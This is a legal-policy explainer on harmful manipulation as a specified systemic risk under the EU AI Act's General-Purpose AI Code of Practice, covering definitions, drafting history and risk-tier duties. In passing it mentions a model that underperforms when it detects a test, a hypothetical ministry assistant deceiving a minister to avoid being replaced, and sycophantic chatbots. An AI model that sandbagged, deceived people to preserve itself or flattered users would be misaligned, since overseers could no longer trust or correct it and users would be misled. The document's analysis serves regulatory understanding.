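# Harmful manipulation as a specified systemic risk in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

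## The EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it covers AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models that many of these systems run on, and it places extra duties on companies that supply the most capable ones. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that details how companies can meet those duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to assessing four named risks for every model in the most capable class. One is harmful manipulation, which is roughly the use of a model to distort what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

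A company's obligations on harmful manipulation depend on whether the Act's extra duties apply to its models and on how much legal force the Code has.

### Which models the extra duties cover

*Article 3* of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces online, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet reached the market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a rougher everyday test, which a model meets if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic a computer performs.

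The Act treats a risk as "systemic" only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of firms that build on a model.

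The definition refers to the most advanced models of the day, so the standard changes as models improve. A model at the frontier in 2025 may be well behind it two years later. The same wording makes it hard to classify a harm as systemic if much weaker models could cause it just as easily. Manipulation may be such a harm, since it isn't obvious that persuasive text needs a frontier model.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the wording in force since 27 July 2026, sets out two routes by which a model can enter the top class. Technical tools and benchmarks may show that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission may decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because measuring capability is slow and open to dispute, the Act also presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more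 than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's rough threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model.

Under Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a provider must notify the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of knowing that it will. The provider may contest the classification by showing from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk, whatever its training compute, according to the summary of the Commission's guidelines in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge.

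It is unclear how many companies will owe the systemic-risk duties, and this worried the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter. In a statement attached to the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would owe these duties. Their examples of models in scope were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since overtaken. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold, find measures other than compute, or make contesting the presumption fast and reliable.

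By May 2026 the Commission was describing the threshold as "currently under review", but the consolidated Act of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. If it stays there while training budgets grow, duties designed for about a dozen of the richest AI developers will also apply to firms with far smaller evaluation teams. Those firms would find it much harder to meet some of the Code's demands on manipulation, such as doing state-of-the-art testing and using independent outside evaluators.

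### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 53* has the full wording of these rules.

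Providers of models with systemic risk owe four further things, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*:

- They evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, together with the sources of those risks, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
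- They track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They keep the model and the physical infrastructure behind it adequately secure against cyberattack.

Manipulation appears nowhere in that article. Nor do biological weapons or cyber offence. The Act obliges a company to deal with "systemic risks" and leaves open which ones they are, so for manipulation almost all of the detail comes from the Code. (The Act does mention manipulation elsewhere: Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists manipulative or deceptive techniques among the practices that Article 5 has banned outright since February 2025. That is a separate rule, and a company can comply with it and still have Article 55 work to do.)

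### The Code and its legal weight

Under the Act, a code of practice fills the gap until harmonised standards are ready. These are European standards, adopted at the Commission's request, that the EU usually uses to turn broad legal duties into technical detail, and they take years to write. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the Code as a bridge across that period. Article 56 provides for such codes and tasks the AI Office with encouraging their review.

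Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the Code of Practice. The process began in July 2024 and, by the European Commission's count, involved more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops across three rounds of consultation. Participants included model providers, academics, civil society groups, copyright holders and member states. On 1 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board, where the member states sit, agreed that the Code was adequate.

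The Code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the manipulation requirement, corresponds to Article 55 and is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most capable models.

Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but it gives a presumption of conformity only to those that comply with a harmonised standard. Article 53(4) makes the same distinction for the duties of ordinary providers. The text therefore does not support the expectation in Mondaq's *AI Act*, a law firm's look back at the Code's publication, that signatories will benefit from a "presumption of compliance". Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*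 and Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* both report the caveat that adherence to the Code is not in itself "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

A presumption of conformity would require the regulator to show that a company following the Code was nonetheless in breach. Without one, following the Code is the company's best argument, but the Commission can still find it insufficient. The AI Office could therefore decide that a signatory's assessment fell short of Article 55 even if the signatory had fully followed the manipulation provisions.

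Adhering to the Code still brings a considerable practical advantage. In its answers to providers, the European Commission has committed to focusing its enforcement for these companies on whether they keep to the Code. A company that stays out must show compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain why those measures suffice, for instance by comparing them with the Code in a gap analysis, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that reject it, because an honest gap analysis would have to cover how the company deals with harmful manipulation.

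The Code formally creates no obligations of its own, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office is to review the text at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027 if the period starts at publication. A review could change the list of named risks, and signatories would then be invited to sign the new version.

### Four named risks and the work they trigger

Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter names four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Every signatory has to include these four in its list of systemic risks. For other dangers, such as risks to public mental health or from concentration of power, each signatory follows a structured process to decide for itself whether its model poses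 them.

The signatory first identifies the risks and writes scenarios of how each could come about. It then analyses each risk using model evaluations, information from outside the company and risk modelling, and estimates its probability and severity. It decides whether the risk is acceptable using criteria set in advance in its Safety and Security Framework. If not, it adds mitigations, or restricts or withholds the model, and repeats the assessment. Before release, it reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report.

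The Code groups the sources of risk under three terms that it uses throughout. A *capability* is what a model can do, and the Code's list of fourteen includes the ability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive". A *propensity* is what a model tends to do, such as using its capabilities in harmful ways, including to manipulate people. An *affordance* is what the model's tools, access and setting make possible. The Code lists affordances together with other features of a model's surroundings, including the number of end-users, the release strategy, access to tools and how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

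Capability, propensity and affordances for manipulation can vary independently. A model that writes very persuasive political messages on request, but never tries to sway anyone unprompted, has high capability and low propensity. Whether it endangers an election then depends largely on its affordances: whether a campaign can connect it to personal data and thousands of accounts, and whether anyone is watching for that pattern of use. The Code's provisions on evaluation mention all three, along with the model's actual effects. But the Code only requires signatories to define their risk tiers, the thresholds they use to judge whether a risk is acceptable, in terms of capability.

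### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is a special case. It signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. On manipulation its commitments are the same as OpenAI's or Google's.

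The European Commission's list of signatories had 28 names on 17 April 2026. By September it had lost eight and gained one, AI Studio Delta. The large American developers and Mistral were on both versions. Being on the list does not mean that a company has a model with systemic risk, because the Commission invites every provider of general-purpose models to sign, and providers without such a model may still sign the safety chapter.

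Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, and wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". The Act still applies to Meta, which has the same four duties under Article 55 as other providers for any model with systemic risk that it places on the EU market.

### Dates

The duties and the power to enforce them arrived a year apart:

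- 2 August 2025: the duties began to apply to newly released models. For the first year the AI Office promised signatories good faith if they had not yet implemented everything.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including the power to impose fines.
- 24 August 2026: the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, as the lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reported that December.
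- 2 August 2027: models already on the market before August 2025 must comply.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment and credit-scoring software, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so since the summer of 2026 the companies on the Commission's list have been answerable for their systemic-risk assessments, including those for manipulation.

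## What the Code means by harmful manipulation, and how the wording was settled

A signatory's duties on harmful manipulation all start from a three-sentence entry in Appendix 1.4 of the safety chapter. The drafters rewrote this entry in every version of the Code and cut some phrases that would have settled questions companies now have to decide for themselves.

### The definition, element by element

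In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final text, harmful manipulation covers risks that come from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion works by targeting either large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers", and the methods are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The risk includes "significantly enhancing capabilities" for those three things. According to the entry, the likely damage is to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

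The word "enabling" defines the risk by what a model makes possible, as it does in the entries for weapons and cyber-attacks. No distortion has to have happened yet, since the signatory assesses the model before release. But the second sentence requires the model to contribute "significantly", so correcting the spelling in a propagandist's leaflets would not be enough. The text gives no baseline for measuring that contribution. A company could compare its model with the same propagandist working alone, with last year's model, or with a free model that anyone can download. It will find far less risk if it picks the free model than if it picks the propagandist working alone.

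The weapons and cyber entries also cover "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The manipulation entry has no such phrase, perhaps because nobody needs special skill to try to persuade people. It is therefore unclear whether the entry covers a model that only makes manipulation cheaper. A model that writes no better than a hired propagandist but lets one person do the work of two hundred has probably enhanced that person's capability for persuasion, because reaching a large population mostly takes volume. Under the glossary, whatever follows "including" is a minimum, so the entry can also extend to forms of manipulation that it doesn't name.

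The Code's glossary does not define "strategic", "distortion" or "persuasion". "Strategic" most naturally means that someone uses the influence to pursue a goal, rather than influencing people by accident. A health ministry's chatbot might use accurate information to persuade a large number of hesitant parents to vaccinate their children. Few people would want to list that as a systemic risk, but only the word "distortion" excludes it, and the Code gives no test for telling distortion from ordinary success at changing people's minds.

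The glossary does define deception, as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". This definition depends on the behaviour's effect and requires no intention to mislead. It also covers a model that evades oversight, for example by underperforming when it detects a test, so it applies to the loss-of-control entry too. It fits slightly awkwardly when a person uses a model only to write out their own lies, although the model's output would still produce the false beliefs.

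A change in either behaviour or beliefs is enough, so shifting a population's beliefs counts even if nobody votes or spends differently as a result. The text does not give a number for "large populations" or list the offices that count as "high-stakes decision-makers". Ministers, judges, central bankers and generals very likely qualify, and the head of a power company probably does too. Manipulating one such person is enough, but manipulating a private individual who belongs to no targeted population falls outside the entry, however severe the harm.

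The entry uses the word "particularly" to emphasise multi-turn interactions and situations where people are "unaware of or cannot reasonably detect" the influence. In a multi-turn interaction, a model exchanges many messages with a person and can learn what persuades them and adjust. Since "particularly" only adds emphasis, a single message can also qualify, as can open influence.

In this respect the Code's concept is wider than the ordinary one. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an early legal analysis of the Commission's proposal for the Act, sets out four conditions that conduct must meet to count as manipulation. The manipulator must act intentionally, act covertly, use another person's decision-making for the manipulator's own ends, and do so by exploiting some vulnerability. The Code's entry doesn't require covertness or a vulnerability, and its closest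 equivalent to intention is the word "strategic". An open, relentless and very effective propaganda campaign could therefore be harmful manipulation under the Code but not manipulation under the paper's definition.

The Code sets a low threshold for harm. It describes capabilities that "could" undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, so a signatory doesn't need to find that anyone has been harmed. Its example is exploitation based on protected characteristics, such as a person's ethnicity or religion.

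Appendix 1.3, the Code's list of risk sources, includes the capability to manipulate and several other sources that bear on manipulation. Planning over long periods, working with audio and video, and operating autonomously all help a model influence people, as does a tendency to produce misinformation or to obscure where information came from. The list also includes circumstances outside the model, such as scalability and the vulnerability of the social environment that a model may affect.

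The drafters didn't assign these sources to the four named risks. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether AI benchmarks can support compliance with the Code, a team of experts did so. They linked harmful manipulation to the handling of several kinds of media, because of deepfakes, and traced its root to a model's possible divergence from human well-being. That explains a chatbot that manipulates people unasked, but not paid propaganda, where the model does exactly what its user wants. Each signatory has to match sources to risks for itself, so two companies could test quite different things when assessing harmful manipulation.

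### Three cases

A political consultancy might connect a frontier model to voter data and several thousand online accounts in the month before a national election. The model would hold long private conversations with voters under invented identities and adapt its arguments to each one. This would meet every element of the definition. The consultancy would be strategically targeting a large population through persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, over many turns, and the voters could not tell what was happening. It would still meet the definition if every factual claim the model made about the candidates were true, because the false identities are themselves deceptive. The case would be weaker only if the model added little, for instance if the consultancy's staff wrote the messages and used the model to translate them.

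A lonely man might talk for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything he says, and end up in hospital after it praises his plan to stop taking his medication. The definition does not cover this case, because he is one private person who holds no office and nobody set out to change what he believed.

The case is harder if the same flattery reaches millions of users and the company kept it in the product because flattered users come back. That involves a large population and something like a strategy. On a strict reading, "targeting" means aiming at what people do or believe, whereas the company wanted its users' time. A broader reading could rely on Recital 9 of the chapter, under which signatories interpret Appendix 1, where it is in doubt, in good faith and in light of the probability and severity of harm. The strict reading seems more natural, but the broader one is defensible,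 since returning to a product for hours a day is a behaviour.

The company has other duties in either case. Appendix 1.1 includes public mental health among the examples that signatories must draw on when they compile their own lists of risks. Signatories must also report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to a person's mental or physical health.

Finally, suppose an impostor uses a model to clone the voice of a finance minister's trusted colleague and, over a week of messages and calls, convinces her that a large bank is about to fail. She acts on that belief. This case falls within the definition even though there is only one victim, because of the office she holds. The model makes the impersonation convincing and helps sustain it.

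Harmful manipulation can also occur without an impostor. If the ministry's own AI assistant misled the minister to avoid being replaced, the signatory would have to treat the scenario as loss of control as well, because the Code's entry on that risk lists deception as one way control can fail.

### The ban in Article 5 and the Digital Services Act

Two other EU rules cover some of the same conduct. Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative AI practices, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce their own systemic risks.

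| | Harmful manipulation in the Code | Article 5 ban | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Signatories that provide a model with systemic risk | Anyone who markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Harm needed | None yet; the capability could undermine democracy or rights | Significant harm to a person or group, actual or reasonably likely | Actual or foreseeable negative effects, including on elections, civic discourse and rights |
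| Role of intent | "Strategic" implies a purpose, without settling whose | An objective or an effect of distorting behaviour is enough | None |
| Result | Assess the risk, and mitigate it if it is unacceptable | The practice is illegal | Assess the risk and mitigate it |

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Article 5 ban was narrower than the law that followed. As *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes it, the proposal covered subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort a person's behaviour, resulting in physical or psychological harm. The adopted Article 5(1)(a) adds purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, and it also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, regardless of their makers' intent.

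Article 5 offers the man with the chatbot more protection than the Code does, because significant harm to one person is enough. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and plain flattery may be none of these. In the minister's case, the ban applies to the impostor, who is already breaking the law and is unlikely to be deterred. Only the company that supplies the model can be made to act in advance, and the Code places the duty on that company.

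The Digital Services Act regulates the platforms where content spreads. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) sets out the Act's four categories of risk: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and public health, minors and gender-based violence. In the election case, a large social network would have to consider how its recommender system amplifies the consultancy's accounts. The Act would not usually cover a week of calls to a minister, or private conversations in an app below the user threshold. The paper describes the Digital Services Act as concerned with "horizontal" spread among users, and the AI Act with "vertical" diffusion into the products that firms build on a model.

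The AI Act and the Digital Services Act overlap when a company builds a model into a very large platform, as Microsoft has done with Bing. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the company can presume that meeting its platform duties also fulfills its AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. This could become a shortcut for companies assessing manipulation risks, since the Digital Services Act covers effects on elections. Hacker and colleagues object that the presumption makes sense only if the company assesses the model and platform together. Testing the model alone misses how the platform amplifies its output, and an ordinary platform audit can miss what the model adds. The presumption also looks weak for the deception of decision-makers, which has little to do with how content spreads among a platform's users.

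### How the wording changed between drafts

Three drafts came before the final Code. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) dates the first to 14 November 2024. The second followed on 19 December, according to the European Commission (2025), and the third in March 2025. Each draft listed the risks that every signatory must assess, and the list shrank from six to four.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
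|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
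| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

The first draft, which the European Commission published under the chairs' names, called the manipulation entry "Persuasion and manipulation". The entry covered "large-scale disinformation or misinformation", and its examples of harm included election interference, loss of trust in the media and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". It was so broad that it could have applied to an honest chatbot that gave everyone the same bland answer to a difficult question. The chairs knew the list was unsettled, and asked readers which criteria should make a risk systemic.

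The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in December, renamed the risk "Large-scale, harmful manipulation", dropping persuasion from the title. It also removed misinformation from the entry and shifted the focus to coordinated campaigns. It added a condition that the risk be "specific to high-impact capabilities", with autonomy, persuasion and manipulation as examples.

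The chairs also published the considerations behind their choice of risks. A risk had to have sufficient recognition in major international frameworks, model providers had to be able to assess it meaningfully, and earlier work had to show that at least parts of it could be assessed. The chairs acknowledged that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it. Manipulation is a plausible example, since much of the harm happens in other companies' products.

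The AI Office added a note to that draft saying that "systemic risk" is a concept from the Act and has to mean the same thing for all companies, whether or not they sign the Code. The list might therefore belong in the Office's guidelines instead, the note said. The final Code kept the list.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) redefined harmful manipulation around its effect on individual victims. It became the "targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons" that leads them to "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", with "significant harm on a large scale" as the actual or likely result. The entry also mentioned multi-turn interaction, high-stakes decision-makers and large-scale fraud for the first time. Most of this language is close to Article 5, and the drafters made the connection explicit with a rule of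 thumb. The risk exists if it "cannot, without reasonable doubt, be ruled out" that the model would let an AI system use the manipulative or deceptive techniques in the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, "irrespective of the intention" of whoever supplies or runs that system.

That rule would have been nearly impossible to meet. Any fluent model can power a product that deceives people, so no company could rule out that use beyond reasonable doubt. The core definition was also hard to apply, because a company would have needed evidence, before release, that people would have decided otherwise without the model.

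The July text dropped both, along with fraud, the requirement of large-scale harm and every reference to Article 5. The "targeted" distortion of "persons" became the "strategic" distortion of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The final text also covered beliefs as well as behaviour, restored democratic processes, which the March entry had left out, and added a sentence about influence that people cannot detect. The chairs explained their changes in notes to the earlier drafts but not in the final text, so any account of this last rewrite is partly guesswork. They most likely wanted a risk that companies could assess in advance. But "strategic distortion" has no equivalent of the Commission guidelines that could be used to interpret the March wording.

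The March entry expressly included "the propensity of models to manipulate", a phrase that matters for chatbots that flatter their users. The July entry also drops this phrase and refers only to enhancing capabilities, though propensity remains in the general list of risk sources in Appendix 1.3. Under the March wording, there was a fair case that the entry covered a model that drew very large numbers of people into harmful decisions without anyone intending it. That case is much weaker under the final wording.

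Unlike manipulation, discrimination was left off the compulsory list of risks. The November draft defined the risk as large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. The December draft excluded the lawful exercise of free expression and any intentional misuse, and located the risk in "model propensities". The March draft moved discrimination to a list of other risks for potential consideration, with privacy, child sexual abuse material and the environment. The chairs wrote that they had focused the compulsory list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered some of the omitted risks serious, but better handled by the Act's rules on AI systems or by the EU's data protection, platform and digital markets laws.

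The final text treats the optional risks a little more firmly. Fundamental rights are one of five types of risk in Appendix 1.1, and according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must compile a list of potential risks from those types. The examples they must draw on include non-discrimination, freedom of expression and democratic processes. But each company still chooses among them, and the duty to set measurable risk tiers is strict only for the four named risks.

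### Whether manipulation belongs on the list

According to Hacker and colleagues, participants in the negotiations disagreed considerably about what "systemic risk" should cover. Some wanted to concentrate on the most extreme dangers to society, the traditional concern of AI safety. Others wanted equal concern for fundamental rights, because rights violations are more likely to happen soon and to affect many vulnerable people. Opponents of making companies address these risks argued that doing so would create more uncertainty and make costs harder to calculate. The chairs of the safety chapter supported a narrow scope. In the statement they issued with the final Code, they asked the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier AI.

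Hacker and colleagues call the outcome a compromise with a "fundamental rights gap". None of the four compulsory risks is about fundamental rights, and only the entry on manipulation mentions them. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies or the AI Office will give much attention to discrimination, or to models that produce false information on a large scale, while only those four risks are compulsory.

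The Act doesn't settle who was right. Recital 110, as *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes it, gives examples of systemic risk that include negative effects on democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content". These examples can be used to support including both manipulation and discrimination. The chairs' point about other laws doesn't separate the two either, because Article 5 and the Digital Services Act deal with manipulation too. Any good reason for keeping manipulation and dropping discrimination would have to come from Appendix 1.2, which sets out what makes a risk systemic.

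Its three essential characteristics are the conditions in the Act's own definition: specificity to high-impact capabilities, market impact and spread at scale.

Specificity is the difficult criterion, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of it. If "risk" means a category, such as disinformation or cyber-attack, hardly anything qualifies, because older models already pose risks in every category. If it means a level, a risk qualifies when its combined probability and severity are significantly higher with the most advanced models than with weaker ones. The loosest reading requires only that the risk come from capabilities that advanced models have, such as producing text, even if weaker models have them too. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a reading this broad because it would cover discrimination and false information, but they conclude that the law supports the reading based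 on levels. The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as specific to the most advanced models, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capability.

On that reading, manipulation qualifies only if better models manipulate significantly better. This is doubtful for a single leaflet, because a model that already writes fluent, well-argued prose may have little room to become more persuasive. It is more plausible for long conversations, where a model benefits from keeping track of what a person has said, planning several steps ahead and working in voice and video as well as text. The drafters may have had this in mind, since the phrase about multi-turn interactions first appeared in the March draft, where they also reported narrowing the list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

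On the level-based reading, as Hacker and colleagues note, a risk that is roughly equal in advanced and less advanced models does not count as systemic, even if it is high in absolute terms. Oddly, if the most advanced models stop becoming more persuasive and weaker models catch up, manipulation would no longer be a systemic risk once almost any model could do it well.

A signatory cannot use this argument to drop manipulation, which is on its compulsory list regardless. It can use the argument to read the entry narrowly, because Recital 9 refers signatories to the Act's definition of systemic risk when Appendix 1 is in doubt. A company outside the Code, such as Meta, could contend that its model poses no systemic risk of manipulation at all, and the AI Office would then have to make its case from the Act alone. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk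 into a flexible but uncertain legal category rather than resolving the uncertainty around it. Some of the practical meaning is now being worked out in meetings. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that harmful manipulation was one of two main topics when the Commission convened the third Signatory Taskforce.

A significant impact on the EU market is easy to show for large-scale fraud, which costs money directly. It is harder to show for the manipulation people worry about most, such as stealing an election, because the harm may not show up in any market figure. Karathanasis, in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, finds the Act's wording ambiguous here, with "high-impact" and "significant impact" so similar that readers could confuse the source of a risk with the extent of its effects. Hacker and colleagues reject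 a purely commercial reading because the definition mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and those rights are part of the market that EU law has built. They concede that the wording isn't conclusive. The drafters evidently assumed the broader reading too, since they kept democratic processes and deleted fraud, the one example that would clearly qualify on the commercial reading.

Harmful manipulation more easily meets the criterion of spread through the value chain. A developer that builds a companion app, an advertising tool or campaign software on a persuasive model passes the model's persuasive ability on to its customers. Deceiving one minister is a poor example of this spread, although the capability used to do it can spread in the same way.

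Appendix 1.2 also lists six contributing characteristics, which strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic. Whether manipulation grows with capability is still an open question, as discussed above. The risk grows with reach when the target is a population, but manipulating one decision-maker can be enough to do great damage. A campaign in the last days before a vote can work too quickly for anyone to correct it, while a slow drift in what people believe gives others time to notice. An election result is hard to reverse, but a mistaken belief can often be undone. A deceived official can set off a chain of further harm, as in a bank run. The impact can also be asymmetric, as the appendix describes, because a handful of people with a good model and many accounts could affect millions.

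Discrimination fits this list less well, at least as the December draft framed it. It spreads with reach and can persist for years, but it usually builds up through many routine decisions, and few cases involve a small group causing sudden damage. Most importantly, the December draft described discrimination as a matter of propensity, whereas the Act's test is about capabilities, and nothing suggests that more capable models discriminate more. The Act's definition therefore gave the drafters a defensible legal reason to treat discrimination and manipulation differently, but that reason doesn't show that manipulation does more harm. Hacker and colleagues propose changing the definition so that the Act recognises systemic risk wherever it arises, with separate thresholds, such as compute or company size, to decide which providers owe the extra duties.

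The same reason, applied consistently, also counts against listing some manipulation. A model that flatters or misleads people unprompted does so because of its propensities, and smaller models may do it just as much. The case for keeping manipulation on the compulsory list is strongest for deliberate use of a very capable model, in conversations that no platform regulator sees or against officials whom the platform law doesn't protect. It is weakest for mass-produced political text, which older models can already write and the largest platforms must already watch for.

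## Setting a risk tier for manipulation and deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Manipulation is on the Code's compulsory list, so every signatory must take it through the full risk assessment. Most steps leave the company plenty of discretion, but the duty to define risk tiers is much stricter. Companies will probably find that duty harder to meet for manipulation than for any other named risk.

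### Scenarios

Under Measure 2.2, a signatory develops "appropriate" scenarios in which each risk might materialise, and decides how many to write and in how much detail. A useful manipulation scenario would specify who is trying to influence whom, what access they have to the model, and how much they could achieve without it. A consultancy targeting voters before an election and an impostor deceiving a finance minister need separate scenarios. A company can recruit thousands of volunteers and measure whether a chatbot changes their political views, but it can't run a study of that size on finance ministers, and results from volunteers may be a poor guide to how a sceptical official with a staff of advisers would respond.

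The choice of scenarios also affects how rigorously the company must test. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, evaluators must be at least as skilled at getting the most out of a model as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario. A company whose scenarios include only amateurs can therefore test less rigorously than one whose scenarios include a foreign intelligence service.

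Companies have few examples to follow when they set a risk tier for manipulation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, publishes a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), that developers can adapt when they write their own frameworks under the Code. It includes four sample scenarios for cyber offence, such as a self-spreading worm and an attack on a power grid that causes outages of more than a week. It also has two for chemical and biological weapons and a long list for loss of control, but none for manipulation.

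### Evidence and estimates

Measure 3.1 requires "model-independent information", or evidence that isn't tied to one model. The Code's suggested methods include literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and surveys of the public, including vulnerable groups. For the election scenario, a company might read the research on political campaigning, study influence operations that platforms have exposed, and check whether a free model could do the same thing.

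This evidence matters more for manipulation than for most risks, because laboratory tests don't measure some of the most important quantities. An experiment can measure how far a conversation changes someone's view that afternoon, but the company mostly has to look elsewhere to find out how many people a real campaign could reach and whether they will still hold the new view on polling day. Much of the relevant expertise is in political science and psychology, but METR's template suggests consulting specialists in fields "like cybersecurity, virology, machine learning, and AI governance".

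Risk modelling, under Measure 3.3, turns the scenarios into pathways from the model to the harm. In the election case the path might run as follows:

1. A campaign gets access to the model and avoids or defeats its safeguards.
2. It reaches a large number of voters without the platforms shutting down its accounts.
3. The conversations change how some of those voters intend to vote.
4. Enough of the changes last until polling day.
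5. The election is close enough for them to matter.

The model's persuasiveness mainly affects the third step. A company that tests only persuasiveness has to guess at the other steps, and those guesses can easily affect the answer more than the test does.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. This can be a single word such as "moderate", a matrix that combines likelihood with impact, or a range of probabilities set against a range of damage. The Code's quantitative example expresses damage in euros. That suits a cyber-attack on a bank, but the harm from a stolen election can't sensibly be measured in euros. Companies will probably describe the severity of manipulation in words, which the Code allows. A good estimate would still show how it depends on each step of the pathway, since "moderate" could mean a likely campaign with little effect or an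 unlikely one with an enormous effect.

### The rule on tiers

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define tiers for each systemic risk they have identified. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities, though signatories may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics. At least one must be a tier that the model has not reached.

If a risk doesn't suit tiers, a signatory can use other criteria to decide whether it is acceptable. A company assessing discrimination, for example, could argue that no particular level of capability makes a model discriminate. This exception doesn't cover the four specified risks, so a signatory must define tiers for manipulation even if it has a strong argument that manipulation doesn't come in measurable steps.

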